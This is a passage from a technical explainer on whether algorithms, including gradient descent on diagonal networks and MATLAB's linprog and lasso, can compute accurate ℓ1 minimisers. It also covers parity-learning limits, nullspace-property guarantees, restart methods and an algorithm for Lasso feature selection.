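Wind and colleagues solved the same system numerically for several values of d, α and p. They report that the error always falls at the rate αᵖ, with a constant that grows as d shrinks. For p = 3 this agrees with α³/d³, as long as α is well below d. For p = 2 the reported rate cannot be right, because the exponent is 2d, which is less than 2 for every d below 1. At d = 0.01, reducing α tenfold eventually multiplies the unwanted weight by about 0.955, whereas a rate of α² would multiply it by 0.01. The formula agrees with their theorem, in which the exponent for p = 2 depends on A.

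### Training time

A start of α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is more practical than it looks. Double-precision arithmetic can store numbers down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸, which covers this start but not the 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ required at d = 0.001. At depth 2, the wait before a weight becomes noticeable grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Here it is about 115 units of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) uses the same logarithmic time scale to describe small starts.

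Depth changes the required α enormously but has little effect on the training time. The second weight falls behind the first only because its gradient is smaller by the factor 1 − d, so the gap between them builds up at a rate proportional to d. To end with an unwanted weight of 0.01, the flow needs a time of at least about

- 1.15/d for p = 2
- 1.21/d for p = 3
- 1.13/d for p = 4.

A deeper network therefore avoids the tiny numbers but not the wait, which grows without limit as d approaches zero.

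The guarantees in the proof are far more pessimistic. For p = 3, d = 0.01 and α = 0.0027, the flow is practically finished after about 125 units of time, but the formula gives more than 10¹⁰. The corresponding limit on the step size is 1 divided by a number with more than 20 trillion digits. The contradiction still holds because it only requires an algorithm that halts, but the formulas are unsuitable for planning a training run.

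### Where the constants blow up

The bound on the distance to the minimiser comes from an intermediate inequality, in which m is the ℓ1 minimiser with the lowest Qₚ:

‖x_α − m‖₂ ≤ C_A·(‖x_α‖₁ − ‖m‖₁).

The constant C_A converts an excess in the ℓ1 norm into a distance. In the two-weight example, it is about 1.41/|d| for small nonzero d. For d = 0.01 and α = 0.01 at depth 2, the excess is 0.0048 and C_A is 141, so their product is 0.68. This is exactly the distance from the endpoint (0.524, 0.481) to (1, 0), so the inequality holds with equality here.

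At d = 0 the constant drops to about 0.71. Every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is then a minimiser, and the formula for C_A leaves out the direction along the segment because moving along it doesn't change the norm. C_A is therefore very large when d is close to zero but small when d is exactly zero. To compute an upper bound on C_A, a program would have to determine whether d is zero, which it cannot do from finitely many digits.

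For this family, one can refute universal constants without any theory of computation. At d = 0, gradient flow ends at (½, ½) for every α. At any fixed α, the endpoint changes only gradually with d, so for a small enough positive d it is still about 0.71 from the minimiser (1, 0). A universal bound would require a smaller error than this when α is small, so no such bound can hold.

The impossibility theorem rules out getting around this by using a rule that reads the data and picks a suitable α, or by using a different training method with the same limit, because either would be an algorithm for basis pursuit.

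### The exact rate for one data set

Matt and Stöger later found the correct rate for each data set with a unique ℓ1 minimiser. The rate depends on a number ρ, which measures how clearly the minimiser's ℓ1 norm is below those of the other exact fits. Any change to the minimiser's weights that keeps the training predictions the same may reduce the ℓ1 norm of its non-zero weights, but must increase that of the others. ρ is the largest possible ratio of the reduction to the increase, and it is less than 1 because the minimiser is unique. In the two-weight example, raising x₂ by 1 lets x₁ fall by 1 − d, so ρ = 1 − d.

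In the notation used here, their results for small α are:

- At depth 2, the error is proportional to α^(2(1−ρ)), up to constants that depend on the data.
- For p > 2, it is proportional to αᵖ·hₚ(ρ). The factor hₚ(ρ) grows roughly like (1 − ρ)^(−p/(p−2)) as ρ approaches 1.

Substituting ρ = 1 − d gives back α^(2d) and α³/d³. Matt and Stöger were the first to prove lower bounds as well as upper bounds, so the slow rate at depth 2 is real and not a weakness of the proof. The earlier upper bound was loose in places. For d = 0.01 and a distance of 0.01 at depth 2, the formula in the proof by Wind and colleagues requires α to be about 10⁻³⁰², although 10⁻¹⁰⁷ is enough.

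Values of ρ near 1 also arose in simulations that were not designed to be difficult. Matt and Stöger generated random data with 60 examples and 300 features, five of which affected the output, and computed the points that gradient flow would reach. Without noise, the endpoint approached the ℓ1 minimiser quickly at every depth they tried. With noise, the ℓ1 minimiser had many more non-zero weights, ρ was close to 1, and the depth-2 endpoint approached the minimiser only slowly.

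They also measured the distance to the true weights, which matters more to a statistician. With 3 per cent noise, a depth-2 network did not match basis pursuit even when its parameters started at about 0.0003. Networks of depth 3 or more matched basis pursuit from larger starting values.

### Does gradient descent find ℓ1 minimisers?

Gradient descent on these networks is commonly said to find the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Pesme and Flammarion (2023) prove this for depth 2 in the limit of vanishing initialisation in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) recommends starting all parameters at the same small scale to retrieve that solution.

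The statement about the limit is correct, but the order of the limits matters. In Zhao and colleagues' version, training time goes to infinity first, and then the initialisation scale goes to zero. In the opposite order the result is the zero vector, because at any fixed time a network with a small enough initialisation has barely moved. No actual training run reaches either limit, so the practical advice needs a number for how small the initialisation should be.

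If the goal is only a nearly minimal ℓ1 norm, Chou and colleagues' explicit bound gives such a number. The two-weight example shows why this is possible. The norm exceeds the minimum by d·x₂, which at depth 2 is about d·α^(2d). For every d, this excess is at most about 0.18/ln(1/α) at depth 2 and about 0.15α at depth 3. When the wrong feature keeps a large weight, d is so small that the mistake adds almost nothing to the norm.

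If the goal is to find the minimiser itself, the claim holds for each data set separately but doesn't guarantee any accuracy across all of them. Reducing α until the weights stop changing is an unreliable rule of thumb. In the depth-2 example with d = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in α from 0.1 to 0.001 moves x₂ by only about 0.012. With d = 0.001, each reduction would move x₂ by about 0.001, so someone who checks two decimal places would conclude that the weights had settled near (½, ½), about 0.7 away from the minimiser.

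For each data set, some choice of α, training time and step size reaches the required accuracy, but by the theorem, no program can find such a choice for every data set in the class. Wind and colleagues conclude informally that, for certain inputs, neither gradient descent nor any other algorithm can approximate a solution of basis pursuit beyond a certain accuracy, which is too strong if read literally.

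Gradient descent still gives an algorithm that needs one limit, in the sense of the SCI hierarchy. At stage n, a program sets α = 2⁻ⁿ and computes the endpoint of the flow to within 2⁻ⁿ, which it can do because the time and step-size formulas are computable for a fixed α. The outputs approach an ℓ1 minimiser for every A with independent rows and every non-zero y. But the program cannot, at any stage, give a bound on the remaining error that is both valid and useful for all data. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) makes the general point that, for networks that solve differential equations, an error bound for the minimiser of an optimisation problem does not by itself guarantee the accuracy of the network a computer produces.

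### Other data and other networks

The theorem does not rule out a convergence rate for a particular well-behaved data set. In the two-weight problem, if d is known to be at least 0.01, α = 0.0027 at depth 3 keeps the unwanted weight at or below about 0.01 for all such data. The difficulty comes from requiring one rule to also cover data arbitrarily close to a tie.

Parts of the theory of implicit regularisation extend beyond this model. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes an extension to generalised linear functions, which apply a nonlinear function to the weighted sum. If gradient flow converges in that setting, its endpoint again minimises an explicit function among the solutions. Diagonal networks trained to classify can also favour sparse solutions. Neither result by itself establishes the computational barrier in the new setting. Repeating the contradiction would require a bound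 on the distance to a particular minimiser and a separate proof that no algorithm can compute the minimisers of the new problem.

Nobody knows the hidden objective, if there is one, for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers can instead try to estimate the hidden preference from the path that training takes. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests such a method on an effect that David Barrett and Benoit Dherin had already derived, in which gradient descent with small but finite steps follows the gradient flow of a slightly different objective. Such an estimate could indicate what a network's training favours, but it would not show whether an algorithm can compute the favoured solution.

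Different theorems limit the training of other small networks. Boche and colleagues cite a theorem that, for certain simple networks, no algorithm reaches a near-optimal training loss on every possible data set. That result concerns the training loss, not the distance to a minimiser.

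## Do these failures occur in practice?

Standard software returns wrong minimisers, often without a warning, even on problems with two unknowns. But researchers designed those problems to be difficult, and it is less clear whether similar problems arise in ordinary training, or whether they would matter if they did.

### Two unknowns in MATLAB

Bastounis and colleagues gave the two-weight problem to linprog, the linear programming command in the numerical software MATLAB. The coefficient of x₂ was 1 − d for various positive d, so the right answer was always (1, 0). The table gives the distance between that point and the answer from each of linprog's three methods, run with default settings.

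| d | Dual simplex (then the default) | Interior point | Older interior point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0 | 0 | 0.0000007 |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0.00000007 |
| 2⁻²⁶ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 2⁻²⁸ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 |

An error of 1.4 is the distance between the two corners, so two of the methods put all the weight on the wrong feature. The older interior-point method moved towards (½, ½), which is 0.71 from the right answer. In every run, linprog also returned exit flag 1, its code for success. In an example in its current *linprog* manual, MathWorks writes that this flag "indicates that the solution is reliable".

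At d = 2⁻²⁶, the sum of the weights at the wrong corner exceeds the minimum by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so a solver that ignores improvements that small can stop there.

The solver's tolerances caused these errors, long before the data reached the limits of double precision. The impossibility theorem does not explain them, because d was always positive and double precision stores 1 − 2⁻²⁶ exactly.

The MATLAB Blog reports that linprog has since changed its default solver to the HiGHS library, in the R2024a release, and MathWorks has removed the old dual simplex method. HiGHS still stops at a tolerance, so a small enough d might make it fail too, although its initial simplification step may solve a problem this small outright.

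### Slow progress that looks like convergence

MATLAB's lasso command failed at much larger values of d. The test used three examples, two features and λ = 0.1. The outputs equalled the second feature, and the first feature was nearly parallel to it, with a correlation of about 1 − 3d². The minimiser therefore uses only the second feature.

| d | Default settings | Tightest tolerance | Tightest tolerance, almost no limit on iterations |
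|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁷ | Error 0.68 | Correct in 0.02 s | Correct in 0.02 s |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | Error 1.17 | Error 1.17, with a warning | Correct after 1,381.5 s |
| 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻²⁶ | Error 1.17 | Error 1.17, with a warning | No output within 12 hours |
| 2⁻²⁸ and 2⁻³⁰ | Error 1.17 | Error 1.17, no warning | Error 1.17, no warning |

The 1.17 comes from putting all the weight on the first feature instead of the second. According to MathWorks' manual, *Lasso or elastic net regularization for linear models*, the command adjusts one weight at a time and stops when a round changes the weights by a relative amount below 10⁻⁴, or, with a warning, after 100,000 iterations. Here the first feature gets almost all the weight at the start, and each later round moves only an amount proportional to d² to the second. At d = 2⁻¹⁵ that amount is around a billionth, so the default rule stops the command before it has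 converged.

The same arithmetic explains the rest of the table. At the strictest tolerance, 100,000 iterations took a third of a second, so 1,381 seconds corresponds to about 400 million iterations. The number needed grows like 1/d², so d = 2⁻²⁰ would take about 16 days. At d = 2⁻²⁸, the change per iteration is smaller than the gap between 1 and the next number that double precision can store, so it counts as no change even at the strictest tolerance.

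The difficulty again comes from the method, since with two weights a program could solve the problem immediately by trying the few possible combinations of signs. But 2⁻⁷ is only about 0.008, and two features with a correlation of 0.9998 are not unusual.

### Random problems with one equation

Bastounis and colleagues also tested problems that they had not designed by hand. Each had a single equation,

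a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N = y,

with coefficients drawn at random from a uniform, exponential or normal distribution, and y equal to one of the coefficients, chosen at random. They ran a basis pursuit solver called spgl1, and MATLAB's lasso with λ = 0.01, on 1,200 such problems for each setting. A run succeeded if it had two correct digits, meaning that every weight was within 0.01 of the minimiser.

With uniform coefficients, spgl1's success rate fell towards zero as N grew. The ℓ1 minimiser puts all the weight on the largest coefficient. Near-ties for the largest are common here because, among N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest exceeds the second largest by 1/(N + 1) on average, or about 0.001 when N is 1,000.

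When the coefficients are normally or exponentially distributed, the success rate also falls at first, but it must eventually return to 1. The largest coefficient keeps growing with N, which shrinks the minimiser towards zero, until even a program that always outputs zeros is correct to two digits. For the exponential distribution, this takes roughly 10³⁰ unknowns.

The experiment does not fully support the paper's heading for it, "Non-computability is not rare". It measured how often two programs failed under a cap on iterations. Anyone with exact access to the coefficients can solve these problems by picking the largest coefficient. Bastounis and colleagues say their techniques can prove the limiting success rates, but they left those proofs for a later publication.

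A single equation is also an odd use of basis pursuit. The vector that produced y had a weight of 1 on a randomly chosen coefficient, while the ℓ1 minimiser puts its weight on the largest, so even a perfect solver would recover the original vector only about once in N attempts. The experiment shows that near-ties can arise without anyone deliberately creating them, but it does not show how often they arise when there are enough measurements for the minimiser to be useful.

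### Is a low loss enough?

Someone who trains neural networks may reply that these failures don't matter. The wrong corner in the linprog test fits the data as well as the right one. Training needs a low loss rather than a particular minimiser, and large networks routinely reach a low loss.

A perfect fit to the training data, however, does not determine a network's predictions on new inputs. The depth-2 diagonal network with d = 0.01 and a starting scale of 0.001 fits its training example perfectly, but for a new input with only the first feature present it predicts 0.535, while the ℓ1 minimiser predicts 1. Someone who chose this network because it is supposed to favour sparse solutions could not detect the difference from the training loss.

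Image classifiers can differ just as much. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the size of the random starting weights and kept everything else fixed. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and 128 images per step, the network exceeded 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training images for every starting size. Its accuracy on the test images ranged from 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Networks at the two extremes must therefore disagree on at least a quarter of the test images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

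Other training methods largely removed the spread. Under the same conditions, the more elaborate optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon reduced it from 26.5 percentage points to between 4.0 and 4.7. A well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent, with larger steps, momentum, a penalty on large weights and altered copies of the images, left no measurable spread and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy. Das and colleagues chose the low learning rate as a diagnostic, so their result shows what training accuracy can hide but does not describe normal practice. They did not test for an approximation threshold either.

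An ordinary test set was enough to expose the difference, which suggests when the objection holds. If a model is used only for prediction, future inputs resemble the test data, and the loss on those data has been measured, it hardly matters which minimiser training found. Studies of language models mostly support this. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart the predicted word probabilities were in models that differed only in their random seed. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than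 for common ones, so a good average loss is weaker evidence about predictions of rare words.

### When people read the weights

The objection fails if the weights themselves are the result. Sparse autoencoders are a current example. Researchers train them to express a language model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a long learned list, then interpret the features as concepts the model uses. Once the list is fixed, finding a good sparse combination is much like solving Lasso.

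Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the smaller model GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

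The unstable features have little effect on the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity, and this still affected the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. But anyone who treats the list of features as an inventory of the model's concepts gets a partly different inventory from each seed.

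Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span nearly the same subspace, even though the individual features differ. The two-weight problem behaves similarly near a tie, where the data determine the segment between the corners but barely favour any point on it. This resemblance doesn't prove a common cause, because training an autoencoder is not a convex problem, and different starting points can lead to different answers without any computational barrier. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with an ℓ1 penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

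### Parity functions

The objection also depends on training reaching a low loss. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, deeper networks with large starting weights often failed to fit even the training images. For some functions, gradient descent makes no progress even though the network can represent the function and another algorithm finds it easily.

Parity functions are the standard example. Each has d inputs that are 0 or 1 and a hidden subset of them, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs in the subset are 1. Write sᵢ = 1 if input i belongs to the subset and sᵢ = 0 if not. Every example then gives a linear equation in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. With three inputs, the data might be:

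- input 110, output 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- input 011, output 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- input 111, output 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

The first and third equations give s₃ = 1, and then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. Elimination is also fast for large d, so this problem is not NP-hard unless P equals NP. But elimination needs correct labels. Zhao notes that when some are wrong, the known Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm takes subexponential time.

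Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, enough to represent every parity of d inputs. The network learned worse as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing.

They also proved why. Write the outputs as +1 and −1, let h(x) be the hidden parity and p(x) the network's prediction, and average over all inputs. The gradient of the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))² is

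average of p(x)∇p(x) − average of h(x)∇p(x),

where ∇p is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset, and it measures the correlation between h and ∇p. Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so all 2ᵈ of them are uncorrelated with one another. No fixed function can correlate much with many of them, because the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most its own mean square. If G² is the mean square of ∇p, the squared signal about the hidden subset is on average at most G²/2ᵈ.

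For d = 30, the signal is typically no larger than G/32,768. A gradient estimated from B random examples has an error of about G/√B, so detecting the signal in a single step would take around a billion examples. The bound holds for every architecture, so a bigger network doesn't help.

### How far does the parity result reach?

The usual general proof, due to Michael Kearns, covers algorithms that see only approximate averages over the data and never individual examples. Full gradient descent with limited precision fits that description, but stochastic gradient descent doesn't quite, because each step uses particular examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) uses this difference to prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time, with small batches and a carefully chosen starting point that does not depend on the hidden subset.

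Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call that network highly synthetic, but they agree that the older argument is incomplete and give several other problems where it is too pessimistic. They instead prove limits for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For certain periodic functions in d dimensions, which extend parities to continuous inputs, no number of steps polynomial in d is enough to train a standard two-layer network. The loss is so flat that the randomness in each step outweighs the gradient, so the weights move almost at random, and a random direction has an alignment of only about 1/√d with the one the network needs to find.

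Parities over small subsets are much easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a variant of stochastic gradient descent that learns a parity of k out of d inputs from roughly dᵏ⁻¹ examples. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples for k = 3 and 100 million for k = 5. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work in which measured performance barely improves for a long time before such training succeeds, even though gradient descent is gradually strengthening the relevant inputs.

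### A landscape without bad local minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of model in which bad local minima can't fully explain why gradient descent fails on parities.

Their models, tree tensor networks, compute along the branches of a tree. Each node applies a trainable map to the vectors from its branches, and the map is linear in each vector separately. It can multiply two inputs, for example, but not square one. Such maps can compute "and", "or" and "exclusive or", so a tree of modest size can compute any parity. Kearns's result therefore applies to these models, and gradient descent on the average loss cannot learn all their functions in polynomially many steps.

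Even so, Furman and colleagues prove that the landscape is benign in the following sense when the network can represent the target exactly. Every local minimum has zero loss if its parameters have the smallest norm among all those that give the same function. Parameters that start with this smallest-norm property keep it under gradient flow. From any point that lacks the property and has nonzero loss, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems.

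The difficulty may come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero although some directions lead down. A saddle can be extremely flat. Consider the loss

(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_k)²

near the point where all k weights are zero. Raising each weight to a small number ε lowers the loss by only about 2εᵏ. With ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

For the parity of all n inputs, Furman and colleagues examine the tree in which every entry of every node is ½. This tree gives "odd" and "even" the same score for every input. They prove that it is a saddle point of the loss, and that moving a small distance r from it can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1), where the exponent is 33 for 64 inputs.

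Furman and colleagues present this calculation only as an illustration of a possible mechanism. It does not show that training passes near this saddle or how long it would stay there. It also concerns one known function, the parity of all the inputs, whereas the hardness theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset. The benign landscape also depends on assumptions, including a squared loss and a target that the network can represent, and relaxing them can bring back bad local minima.

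Basis pursuit and Lasso also have no bad local minima, but the only hard part in those problems is computing the minimiser. Gradient descent on parities fails even to reach a low loss.

### Do practical tasks contain parities?

Furman and colleagues observe that networks learn practical tasks well, and conclude that those tasks must have some helpful property that parities lack. Nobody has identified that property precisely. The known successes of deep learning are also a biased sample, since people seldom publish or deploy models that failed to train.

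Combining simple steps can easily create parity-like difficulty. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. Recognising a single slope is easy, but with enough images, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress in 20,000 steps. When the training also rewarded correct answers for the individual slopes, 2,500 steps were enough.

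*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* reports a similar effect in training models to reason. On an artificial task built from parities of three inputs, supervised training followed by standard reinforcement learning failed, but AdaBack, which reveals part of a worked solution and adjusts how much it reveals, succeeded. In both tasks, gradient descent succeeded when training included a signal for the intermediate steps, but not when it relied on the final answer alone. These tasks are synthetic, so they do not show how often natural problems have this structure.

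## Under what conditions can accuracy be guaranteed?

An algorithm can guarantee an accurate minimiser if there is never a tie, or close to one, between two distant minimisers. Several theorems give conditions that ensure this for basis pursuit and Lasso. If such ties are possible, an algorithm can still avoid wrong answers by reading more digits of the data until it rules out a tie, but it may never stop. Rounding the data also makes the problem computable, but it can change the answer.

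### The robust nullspace property

Basis pursuit becomes tractable if the matrix A cannot hide a vector that is concentrated on a few entries. Call a vector s-sparse if at most s of its entries are non-zero. A has the robust nullspace property of order s, with constants ρ between 0 and 1 and τ > 0, if

‖v_S‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s)·‖v_rest‖₁ + τ‖Av‖₂

for every vector v and every set S of at most s positions. Here v_S contains the entries of v in S, and v_rest contains the others.

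If two weight vectors fit the data equally well, their difference v satisfies Av = 0, so the last term is zero. Since ‖v_S‖₁ is at most √s·‖v_S‖₂, the property then gives ‖v_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖v_rest‖₁, so the absolute values of any s entries of v sum to no more than those of the remaining entries.

The two-weight matrix (1, 1 − d) lacks this property for every d. The vectors it maps to zero are the multiples of (1 − d, −1), and one of those two entries is always at least as large as the other. A slightly larger problem does have the property:

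x₁ − x₄ = 1, x₂ − x₄ = 0, x₃ − x₄ = 0.

The exact fits are (1 + t, t, t, t). Any two differ by a vector with four equal entries, so ρ = 1/3 for s = 1. The ℓ1 norm of a fit is |1 + t| + 3|t|, which is at least 1 + 2|t|, so the minimiser is (1, 0, 0, 0). The Euclidean distance from a fit to the minimiser is 2|t|. An exact fit whose norm is within 0.001 of the minimum is therefore within 0.001 of the minimiser.

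The general argument is short. Let x be an s-sparse exact fit with its non-zero entries in S, and let x + v be any other exact fit. Then

‖x + v‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ − ‖v_S‖₁ + ‖v_rest‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ + (1 − ρ)‖v_rest‖₁.

Since ‖v‖₁ is at most (1 + ρ)‖v_rest‖₁, it follows that

‖v‖₁ ≤ ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))·(‖x + v‖₁ − ‖x‖₁).

So x is the only minimiser, and a small gap in the objective value implies a small distance from x. The factor relating the gap to the distance depends only on ρ. In the two-weight problem, the corresponding factor was about 1.41/|d|, which has no upper limit.

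### Harmless ties

The property does not keep the data away from ties. Change the right-hand sides in the four-weight problem to 1 + e, 2e and 0 for a small e > 0. Every point

(1 + t, e + t, −e + t, −e + t) with |t| ≤ e

is now a minimiser, with norm 1 + 3e. The original problem is therefore arbitrarily close to problems with several minimisers, and the condition number based on that distance is infinite. But all these minimisers lie within 3e of (1, 0, 0, 0), so picking the wrong one does little damage.

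The polynomial-time problems with an infinite condition number that Bastounis and colleagues describe are of this kind. These problems use matrices common in compressive imaging, such as randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1.

### A barrier at the noise level

With noisy measurements, basis pursuit accepts any x with ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ δ. Bastounis and colleagues consider measurements that come from an s-sparse vector with an error of at most δ. They fix ρ and τ and limit the sizes of A and y. The approximation threshold ε₀ then satisfies

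δ/2 ≤ ε₀ ≤ 16τδ/(1 − ρ).

Above the upper bound, a program can find a minimiser in polynomial time. Below δ/2, no algorithm succeeds on the whole class, even if the measurements are exact.

The threshold is so low because of the nullspace property. Under this property, any vector that satisfies the constraint and has an ℓ1 norm no larger than the true vector's lies within a constant times δ of the true vector. The minimiser can still jump, but only by a distance of that order.

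A barrier of this size rarely matters when the goal is to recover the true vector, because noise can already put the minimiser up to a constant times δ away from it. Computing the minimiser more accurately would not bring the result closer to the true vector. This assumes that δ matches the actual noise. If the measurements are exact, setting δ = 0 removes the threshold, and choosing a positive δ out of caution loses accuracy unnecessarily.

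The upper bound is also more than 480 times the lower one, because the theorem assumes ρ > 1/3 and τ > 10. For ρ = ½, τ = 11 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem guarantees three correct digits and rules out seven, but doesn't settle whether four, five or six are possible.

### Checking the property

Finding the sparsest solution of a linear system is NP-hard, and researchers introduced properties such as the nullspace property because they make the problem tractable. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing the best nullspace constant for a given matrix is also NP-hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no efficient test can measure how well an arbitrary matrix satisfies the nullspace property.

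A cruder but easy test uses the mutual coherence of a matrix, which is the largest absolute cosine of the angle between two of its columns. For s = 1, any coherence below 1 is enough for basis pursuit to recover the sparse vector. The four-weight matrix passes with a coherence of 0.58, while the two-weight matrix has a coherence of 1 and fails the test. For larger s, the test can guarantee recovery only up to about s = √m for m measurements, whereas random matrices usually allow s to grow almost in proportion to m.

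An engineer who designs the measurements can choose A at random from a family in which nearly all matrices have the property. This gives a guarantee with a small probability of failure, although nobody can efficiently confirm that a particular matrix has the property. A statistician whose matrix contains the medical records of 500 patients can't choose the matrix this way. Both must still assume that the true vector is sparse.

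### Faster convergence through restarts

The link between objective gap and distance also speeds up computation. A standard first-order method, which uses only gradients or similar local information, may need a number of steps proportional to D/ε to reach an objective gap of ε from a starting distance D. If halving the initial gap takes 50 steps, reducing it by a factor of 2²⁰ (about a million) would take about 26 million.

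But under the nullspace property, halving the gap also halves the bound on the distance. If the method restarts from its latest point with suitably adjusted settings, the next halving takes only another 50 steps. Twenty rounds, or 1,000 steps, achieve the same reduction.

Adcock, Colbrook and Neyra-Nesterenko (2023), in *Restarts subject to approximate sharpness*, extended this idea to noisy problems. For basis pursuit, their condition is

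distance to the nearest minimiser ≤ (objective gap + constraint violation + η)/α,

where the violation has a weight of √s. The term η accounts for the noise and for any part of the true vector that is not sparse. Both α and η depend on the constants that are NP-hard to compute, so the scheme tries values of α on a logarithmic grid. It converges at the same rate as if the constants were known, until the sum of the gap and the violation falls to η.

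The user can therefore run the algorithm without knowing the constants, but still needs them for a numerical guarantee. Without bounds on α and η, the user cannot convert the result into a number of correct digits or tell when further steps are pointless.

### Networks with a proven error bound

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint of the paper by Colbrook and colleagues, describes how the FIRENETs from the earlier experiment turn this restart method into a neural network. The network unrolls a primal–dual algorithm, so that successive layers carry out successive steps. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the image and a second vector that penalises disagreement with the measurements. It updates both by multiplying by A or its transpose and applying simple nonlinear functions. After a block of steps, it restarts with new settings. The weights come from A and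 formulas, so the network needs no training images.

The error bound has three terms, of which one is proportional to the measurement noise, another measures how far the image is from being sparse, and the last falls exponentially with the number of layers. The bound limits the distance to the true image and assumes a version of the nullspace property, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem that no algorithm can compute certain accurate networks.

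The preprint proves that this assumption holds for imaging under specific sampling conditions. A magnetic resonance scanner measures Fourier coefficients of an image. Most images are nearly sparse in Haar wavelets, though not in pixels. These wavelets record differences between neighbouring blocks at several scales. Coarse scales usually have many significant coefficients and fine scales have few, so the theory sets a separate sparsity limit for each scale. If a prescribed random rule chooses which Fourier coefficients to measure, the matrix has the required property with high probability. The number of measurements needed is proportional to the total sparsity, up to logarithmic factors. A similar result covers Walsh sampling, which uses patterns of +1 and −1 instead of waves.

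The preprint also compares these networks with trained ones. Tiny perturbations, chosen to do as much damage as possible, completely deformed the images produced by AUTOMAP, a trained reconstruction network. A similar search for damaging perturbations to a FIRENET, with considerably more tuning, produced errors of at most the same order as the perturbation. Another network, trained on noisy measurements of ellipses, was also stable, but it almost erased a small detail of a kind absent from its training images. Stability without accuracy is easy to achieve, since a network that always outputs zero is perfectly stable.

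An engineer can satisfy the sampling condition before the scan. The sparsity of the image is harder to establish because the bound depends on the unknown image. Experience with similar images may support the assumption, but past images are least informative when the abnormality is unusual. If the nullspace constants are unknown, a wider network can test several values and keep the result with the lowest objective value, but this also gives no numerical guarantee.

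### An algorithm that may never answer

*When can you trust feature selection?* (Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen, 2023) gives an algorithm for Lasso that does not require the matrix to satisfy a condition such as the nullspace property. The algorithm finds the support of a minimiser, which is the set of features with non-zero weights. A support is either right or wrong, so there is no error tolerance to choose.

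The condition number measures how easily the support can change. Let r be the smallest number such that changing the entries of A and y by at most r can produce a minimiser with a different support. The condition number is 1/r, or infinity if r = 0. In the two-weight Lasso problem, moving both coefficients by |d|/2 creates a tie, so the condition number is 2/|d|. On a problem of this type, MATLAB's lasso command found the right feature at a condition number of 2,000. At 20,000 it selected both features, and at 2 million it selected only the wrong one.

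The algorithm repeats these steps, for n = 1, 2, 3, …:

1. Read every entry of A and y to within 16⁻ⁿ.
2. Solve Lasso exactly for these rounded data.
3. Compute three margins: how far the unused features are from entering the solution, how far the selected features are from being redundant, and the size of the smallest non-zero weight.
4. If the margins are large enough that an error of 16⁻ⁿ could not have changed the support, print the support and stop.

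When it stops, the support is correct for the true data. The number of arithmetic operations is at most proportional to

N³·[log₂(N²M²C)]²,

where N is the number of features, C is the condition number, and M is the largest absolute value in the data or 1, whichever is greater. Because of the logarithm, even a condition number of a billion is manageable in theory.

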